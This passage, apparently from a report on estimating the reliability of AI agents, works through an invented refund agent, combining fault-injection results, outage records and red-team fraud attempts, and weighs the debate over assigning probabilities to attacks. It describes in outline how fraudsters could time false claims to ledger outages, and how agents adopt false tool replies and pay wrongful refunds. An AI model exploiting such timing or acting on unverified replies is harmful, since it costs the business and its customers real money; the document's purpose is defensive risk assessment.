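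The return-date fault gives stronger evidence of a reasoning failure, because every run adopted the false date even though the same reply contained a date that contradicted it. Still, we know only that the contradicting date was in the text the model received.

Timing affects recovery as well. Of the 27 runs that saw the evidence too late, 26 had stopped endorsing the false claim by the end. Of the 17 that saw it in time and still adopted the claim, 14 kept endorsing it. Correcting a statement doesn't undo a payment or a booking, so a tester should check the accounts as well as the agent's final message.

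Automated review makes these distinctions harder to see. One of the better automated judges found 93% of adoptions when the agent had seen the evidence in time, but only 9% when the agent never saw it. If the shop used such a judge, it would miss most cases in which a false reply went unchallenged.

### From an injected fault to a real one

All these tests measure the probability that an agent fails under the injected faults, not its failure rate in use, because the testers decide how often the faults occur. Gupta advises that an agent scoring 90% on a benchmark will probably succeed 70–80% of the time in production. But the heaviest faults in those experiments affected 15–20% of tool calls, a rate Gupta chose, so the results don't justify expecting a drop of that size in general. Estimating the failure rate in use also requires the frequency of each fault, which has to come from operating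 records.

Even the average failure rate across several faults depends on how often each one occurs. Suppose the invented refund agent wrongly pays refunds in 30% of tasks when the ledger hides recent refunds and in 1% when it times out. A test with equal numbers of each fault gives an average of 15.5%. If timeouts account for nine in ten of the affected tasks in real use, the correct average is 3.9%. The shop should therefore report a separate probability for each fault, so that it can recalculate the average when it learns more about how often each occurs.

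Iannillo and colleagues took unusual care to choose realistic faults. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source MCP projects, used a language model to classify the failures described, and injected each kind in proportion to how often it appeared. But people are more likely to report a fault that keeps happening than one that disappears after a minute. Less than 1% of the faults in the mix were single temporary failures, and nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred in the tests were temporary or intermittent. The researchers acknowledge this bias and call their mix a stress test.

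Public reports are therefore useful for choosing which faults to inject, but they are unreliable evidence of how often those faults occur, and they probably underrepresent intermittent ones like Anthropic's word-selection bug. The shop would do better to replay the exact replies its ledger returned during past faults, including the wording of any errors, and to ask the supplier for records of faults at other shops.

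The timing of a fault needs to be realistic too. In one group of tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that losing the message that carried evidence to the final decision-maker reduced the success rate to zero in two of the three arrangements of agents they tested. Losing an earlier message left the success rate between 35% and 76% in those two arrangements. If the shop always broke the ledger at the start of a conversation, it might never see what happens when the ledger fails just before payment.

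More runs don't make up for a narrow choice of faults or tasks. Xu recorded 7,513 trials on each of two computer systems, but all the trials reused the same 24 constructed cases, and Xu warns against treating them as hundreds of independent cases. Similarly, testing 500 refund requests against one ledger fault gives a precise figure for that fault but very little information about other faults.

### Overload and combinations of faults

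Most of these tests examine one task at a time, so no queue can build up. They would miss a failure like Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco blackout.

To test for overload, the shop has to break the ledger under realistic traffic. It could send a test copy of the whole system 1,370 requests an hour for two hours, while real staff check the doubtful claims. This would show how fast the queue grows and what the agent does when nobody answers. The shop would need to repeat the test with faults of different lengths and at different times of day.

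Combinations of faults are harder to test because there are so many. With 20 possible faults, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 combinations of three. Testing each pair on 500 tasks would take 95,000 runs. Software engineers have built tools that explore combinations systematically, and others that use a system's dependencies to pick the faults most likely to spoil the result.

Zhou and colleagues found that agents could recover lost evidence if another source was unaffected, but not if the same fault reached every source. It would therefore be sensible for the shop to start by breaking things that several components depend on, such as its network or login service, though it should also break each component separately. If the ledger and the staff's screens use the same login service, a fault in that service could hide recent refunds and stop anyone from checking the claims.

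Chaos engineering in the live system uses real traffic and dependencies, so it can expose combinations of conditions that nobody thought to include in a test copy. But any wrongful refunds an agent made during the experiment would pay out real money. The shop could limit the experiment to its own staff's accounts and use a fixed rule to block any second refund, but a few staff accounts wouldn't create the load of a busy afternoon.

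## How can the three kinds of evidence be combined into a reliability claim?

Outage records show how often a dependency breaks, and fault injection shows how often an agent fails while the dependency is broken. Multiplying the two gives a failure rate that an assessor can add to the rate from ordinary traffic. Attacks are harder to include because this requires estimating how likely an attack is, and risk analysts disagree about whether that likelihood can be usefully estimated.

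### Adding up unintended failures

Divide the tasks into those the agent handles in normal conditions and those it handles while a particular dependency is broken. The expected number of failures in N tasks is then

N × (s₀p₀ + s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + …)

where s₀ is the share of tasks in normal conditions and p₀ is the failure probability per task in those conditions. For each fault, s is the share of tasks exposed to it and c is the conditional failure probability. The shares must add up to 1.

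| Term | Source |
|---|---|
| p₀ | A random sample of traffic from periods when the dependencies worked |
| s for each fault | Outage and maintenance records, which show how often the fault occurs and how long it lasts |
| c for each fault | Fault injection |
| s₀ | Whatever remains after subtracting the faults' shares from 1 |

Zhao and colleagues derive the same kind of sum for driving scenarios from the law of total probability, which holds for any set of categories that don't overlap and together cover every case. If two faults sometimes occur together, the cases with both therefore need a third category.

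These shares are still needed after every listed fault has been tested because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the remaining risk can be unknown even at 100% coverage. An unlisted fault also stays in the sum. Its tasks count as normal, and the estimate of p₀ reflects them only if the fault occurred during sampling.

### Figures for the refund agent

The table applies this to the refund agent and puts the attack evidence beside it. All the figures are invented.

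| Cause | Evidence | Wrongful refunds a month |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 300,000 clean reviews | At most 10, with 95% confidence |
| Ledger faults | Six episodes in three years, and a 30% failure rate in fault-injection tests | 137 on average, with a range of about 50 to 300 |
| Attack with 1,000 tries | One try in 500 succeeds, and the shop loses 300 refunds before it notices | About 260 on average in a month with such an attack |

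The ledger is faulty for four hours a year, which exposes about 1 task in 2,190, and the agent pays wrongfully in 30% of those. Six episodes in three years are compatible with a long-run frequency of 0.73 to 4.4 a year, which gives the range of 50 to 300. The 30% is also uncertain, by about 4 percentage points, but allowing for that widens the range only to about 44 to 340. As with the split-payment returns, improving the estimate would take more years of records, since more tests would hardly help.

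Adding 10 and 137 gives 147 wrongful refunds a month, which is neither an upper limit nor a best estimate, because 10 is an upper limit and 137 is a best estimate. To get an upper limit on the total, the shop can calculate limits for both sources at 97.5% confidence, which gives 12 for ordinary use and just under 300 for ledger faults. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the chance that either is too low is at most 5%, even if the two errors are related. The shop can then report at most about 310 wrongful refunds a month with 95% confidence, provided that it has the episode length and the 30% right.

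The monthly average also doesn't show whether losses arrive steadily or in bursts. Cox (2009), in *Some Limitations of Frequency as a Component of Risk*, warns that of two equally severe risks, the one with the lower average frequency is not necessarily preferable. Suppose the shop keeps enough cash to cover 200 wrongful refunds a month. A steady 150 a month would never exhaust it. The ledger faults average 137 wrongful refunds a month, but they cause about 820 at a time and would exhaust the reserve in roughly 15% of months.

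The attack figure is different because it depends on an attack. An attacker with 1,000 tries has an 86% chance of succeeding, and 86% of 300 is about 260. To get a monthly average, the shop must multiply 260 by the chance that someone mounts such an attack in a given month.

| Assumed chance of an attack in a month | Average wrongful refunds a month |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6 |
| 10% | 26 |
| 50% | 130 |

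Nothing in the red team's results shows which row is right.

### Does an attack have a probability?

The calculation multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the loss if it does. Counter-terrorism analysts in the United States have long used the same formula, known as "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence", and most of the debate about it comes from their field.

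Its defenders hold that every probability expresses what somebody currently knows, so an analyst can assign one to an attack as well as to a storm. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues claimed in 2010 that there was "no fundamental difference" between the two cases. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking risk down. But the committee described risk as some function of the three, not necessarily their product, so its endorsement is weaker than it may appear.

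Practical decisions are another reason to assign a probability. An insurer needs one, at least implicitly, to set a premium. If it charged the shop the value of 26 refunds a month to cover these attacks, with nothing added for costs or profit, it would be treating the chance of an attack as 10%. A shop that spends its whole budget on a better ledger and nothing on fraud has also made a judgment about attackers, even if it doesn't write down a number.

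In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, the risk analyst Tony Cox (2008) argues that the formula ignores correlations between its three parts, that the resulting risks can't simply be added together, and that ranking risks this way doesn't show where to spend money. He also argues that assigning probabilities directly to an intelligent opponent's actions can produce ambiguous or mistaken estimates, because the opponent adapts.

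Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how an estimate can become wrong because an attacker learns it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker sees the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defenders will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work, so he chooses the third. The attacks the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero. Another attacker might trust the experts' judgment of which attack would work best and choose that one, which would make almost any ranking come true.

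The estimate can also mislead when the attacker never sees it. In another of their examples, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded and nobody had prepared for it. The defender can prepare for one plan, cutting the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or for both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. Defending only against B, the plan more likely to succeed, could be a mistake because the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan will work. The table gives the expected number of deaths, calculated from their figures.

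| What the attacker can find out first | Defend against B only | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(The last row assumes that the attacker picks A if both would work.) The defender has the same information in every row, yet the probability of an attack on A is zero in the top row, 40% in the middle one and 30% in the bottom one. Brown and Cox call such a collection of possible probabilities an "uncertainty set". They recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss, a method called **robust optimisation**. Here that means defending against both plans, but doing so doubles the expected deaths if the attacker can't find out anything.

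Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. In an invented record from the same article, 46% of type A attacks succeeded, compared with only 11% of type B attacks. But type B worked better for both skilled and unskilled attackers. Skilled attackers succeeded in 50% of their A attacks and 10 of their 11 B attacks, while unskilled attackers succeeded in 5% of their A attacks and 10% of their B attacks. Type A had the higher overall rate only because skilled attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who relied on the totals and strengthened the defences against A would push attackers towards the method that works better for them. A shop that ranks fraud methods by their past success rates could make the same mistake.

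### Replies and alternatives

Ezell and Collins replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the proposed alternatives would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample can disprove a general claim.

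They are right about the logic. Their examples show that the formula can give bad advice, but not how often it does in practice. The complaint about scale is also fair. The dispute matters less for some kinds of attack than for others. A shop that sees thousands of clumsy false claims every month can probably predict next month's number reasonably well until it changes its defences. It has no comparable record for fraudsters who study the agent and find a new weakness.

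Cox's preferred alternative is a two-level model, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence accordingly. Suppose each wrongful refund is worth $50 to a fraudster, and a campaign of 1,000 tries costs him $5,000 in time and stolen accounts (invented figures). He can expect about $13,000 in refunds, so he attacks. If the shop learns to detect the fraud after 100 refunds instead of 300, he can expect only about $4,300, so he doesn't attack.

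An assessor who kept the chance of an attack at 10% would conclude that faster detection cuts the average loss from 26 refunds a month to about 9. In the game model, the loss falls from 260 to zero. Neither answer is safe to rely on, because the fixed probability leaves out deterrence and the game model depends on guesses about the fraudster's costs and aims. For example, a fraudster whose campaign cost him $4,000 would still attack despite the faster detection, and the people who ordered 50 Waymo taxis to a dead-end street weren't after money.

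The shop can avoid some of these guesses by reporting the attack as a scenario, in which a fraudster with 1,000 tries has an 86% chance of succeeding and will then take about 300 refunds. It can also report how likely an attack would have to be to change its decision. Ledger faults cost more on average than these attacks unless the chance of an attack in a given month is above 53%, since 137 is about 53% of 260. A manager who can't say whether that chance is 1% or 20% may still be sure that it is below half.

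This doesn't always settle the question, because the break-even chance falls to 19% if the true ledger figure is 50 refunds a month, the bottom of its range. Even so, reporting by scenario seems the better default for a reliability claim. A reader who needs an average can multiply by whatever probability she can defend, whereas she can't easily remove a probability already included in a single total.

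### Counting the same failure twice

Real logs usually include some attacks and outages, so adding separate estimates for them can count the same failures twice. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop reviews 10,000 random tasks a month for a year and finds 18 wrongful refunds among the 120,000. Sixteen occurred during ledger faults, one went to a fraudster, and one was an ordinary mistake. At that rate, the shop makes 150 wrongful refunds a month across all its tasks. Adding the 137 from the ledger calculation would give 287, almost twice the right answer.

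To avoid this, the shop has to sort the reviewed tasks by the conditions under which they ran before it estimates p₀. About 55 of them ran during ledger faults. Excluding those and the fraudster's claim leaves one wrongful refund in about 120,000 tasks, or roughly 8 a month. The shop can then put the ledger and attack estimates alongside this one.

Sorting the failures requires a record of when each dependency was broken. A silent fault may leave no such record, and the failures it causes will then look like ordinary mistakes, as fraud often does. If the shop can't classify a case, it can calculate the result both ways and report the difference.

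The opposite mistake is to leave failures out of both counts. A review team might discard tasks from an outage because the data look abnormal, while the engineers investigating it record how long it lasted but don't count the refunds. The reported failure rate would be too low, even though each team followed its own rules.

### Mixing red-team cases into a traffic sample

Suppose the shop combines its 300,000 clean reviews with a red team's 1,000 false claims, of which the agent paid 20 (invented figures). The combined rate, 20 failures in 301,000 tasks, would suggest about 66 wrongful refunds a month. If the red team had sent 10,000 claims with the same success rate, the figure would be about 645 a month, even though the agent and its customers were the same and the shop had only paid for more red-team work.

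Importance sampling would correct for this if the shop knew how often each test case occurs in real use. The shop can find that out for split-payment returns, but for a new kind of fraud it again has to guess the probability of an attack.

### When attacks and outages come together

An assessor can't safely multiply the probability of an attack by the probability of an outage, because an attacker has good reason to make the two coincide.

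The ledger is faulty for about 1 task in 2,190. A fraudster who sends 1,000 false claims at random times will therefore rarely encounter a fault, and if one in 500 succeeds, he gets about two refunds. But if he notices that recent refunds have disappeared from his account page, sends all 1,000 claims during the next two hours, and the agent pays 30% of them, he gets 300 refunds (invented figures). Attackers might also cause the fault themselves, for instance by flooding the ledger with requests, and the supplier's maintenance records can't be used to estimate how often that will happen.

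The assessor can put limits on the overlap without assuming independence. Suppose 15% of months have a ledger fault and 10% have an attack. If the two were independent, both would occur in 1.5% of months. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from zero, if they never coincide, to 10%, if every attack falls in a month with a fault. The 10% limit holds only if attackers can't change how often faults occur and don't respond to faults by attacking more often.

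Unexpected tool failures may also lead the agent into misconduct that is rare when the tools work. The shop should therefore test an attack during a ledger fault as a separate scenario, because it can't work out the result from tests of each alone.

### Ranges for what users will do

The ordinary-use figure also depends on the operational profile, which the shop knows only approximately. The assessor can account for this uncertainty with **imprecise probability**. She gives a range for each probability she doesn't know exactly, and calculates the lowest and highest results that the ranges allow. Picking the middle of each range would suggest knowledge she doesn't have. If she knows only that second claims on returned gifts make up between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000 of the refund agent's tasks, she reports between 4 and 40 wrongful refunds a month from this weakness.

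Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply imprecise probability to a different part of the problem, the assessor's beliefs before testing. They vary those beliefs within stated ranges and report the spread of results. They model the usage shares as either fixed numbers or probability distributions, and separately tested the effect of changing the shares.

That test used two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o answered 91% of one set correctly and 55% of the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. The table shows the failure rates these scores imply for different mixes of the two sets.

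| Share of questions from the harder set | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 11% |
| 52% | 28% | 13% |
| 90% | 41% | 15% |

Someone who knows nothing about the mix beyond these limits should report a failure rate of 13% to 41% for GPT-4o and 11% to 15% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o's range is wide because its performance was uneven.

More testing reduces the uncertainty from the choice of prior, but not the uncertainty about usage. In one of the researchers' simulations, ten times as much data cut the spread due to different priors from about 0.4 percentage points to 0.06. Narrowing the ranges in the table would require traffic records, not more test questions, and Zhao and colleagues add that the usage profile changes over time.

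For attacks, an assessor who knows nothing about the attacker has to use the full range of probabilities from zero to one, so the average loss is between zero and 260 refunds a month. That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but it can still support a decision based on the worst case, as in Brown and Cox's example of the two plans.

### Frameworks that keep the evidence apart

Some recent frameworks for AI agents separate the three kinds of failure, at least partly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define reliability as a property of an agent's behaviour "under natural variation and incidental faults" and leave adversarial attacks out of their evaluation. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

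Their measure of ordinary variation includes outcome consistency, which shows whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. They measure faults separately, with the ratio

fault robustness = accuracy with injected faults / accuracy without them

which they cap at 1. If the refund agent handles every test request correctly with a healthy ledger and 70% of them with a faulty one, its fault robustness is 0.7. The score would be the same whether the ledger failed twice a year or twice a day, so it can't replace the whole fault term in the sum. But when the ratio is below the cap, multiplying it by the normal accuracy and subtracting the result from 1 gives the conditional failure probability, here 30%.

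The framework also averages its scores for consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. This score does not measure the chance that a task succeeds. An agent that fails a task every time gets the highest possible score for outcome consistency on that task, because the outcome never varies. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from the average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could otherwise get a reassuring score.

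Other frameworks use different categories. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, list robustness to attacks, to faults, to changes in the environment and to rewording as separate properties. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) groups unusual inputs, noise, overload and adversarial conditions under "robustness". A single score under that heading could rise because the agent handles overload better, even if it has become easier to attack.

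The car industry distinguishes broken parts from inadequate designs. As Salako and Muhammad explain, ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is inadequate for the situation, for instance because it misreads a scene. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI components. Malfunctions and inadequate designs correspond only roughly to dependency-driven and sampled failures, since a dark traffic light is neither a broken part of the car nor necessarily a flaw in its design. None of the three documents is mainly about deliberate attacks.

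A **safety case** can combine such evidence without reducing it to one number. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UL 4600 standard provides a structure for examining that evidence in autonomous vehicles. Salako and Muhammad also describe Assurance 2.0, which asks developers to state "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and respond to them. Each claim about the refund agent would have its own defeaters. The ordinary-use limit fails if the reviewers share the agent's blind spot about gifts. The ledger estimate fails if the supplier has since changed its software, and the attack scenario fails if a real fraudster knows something that the red team didn't.
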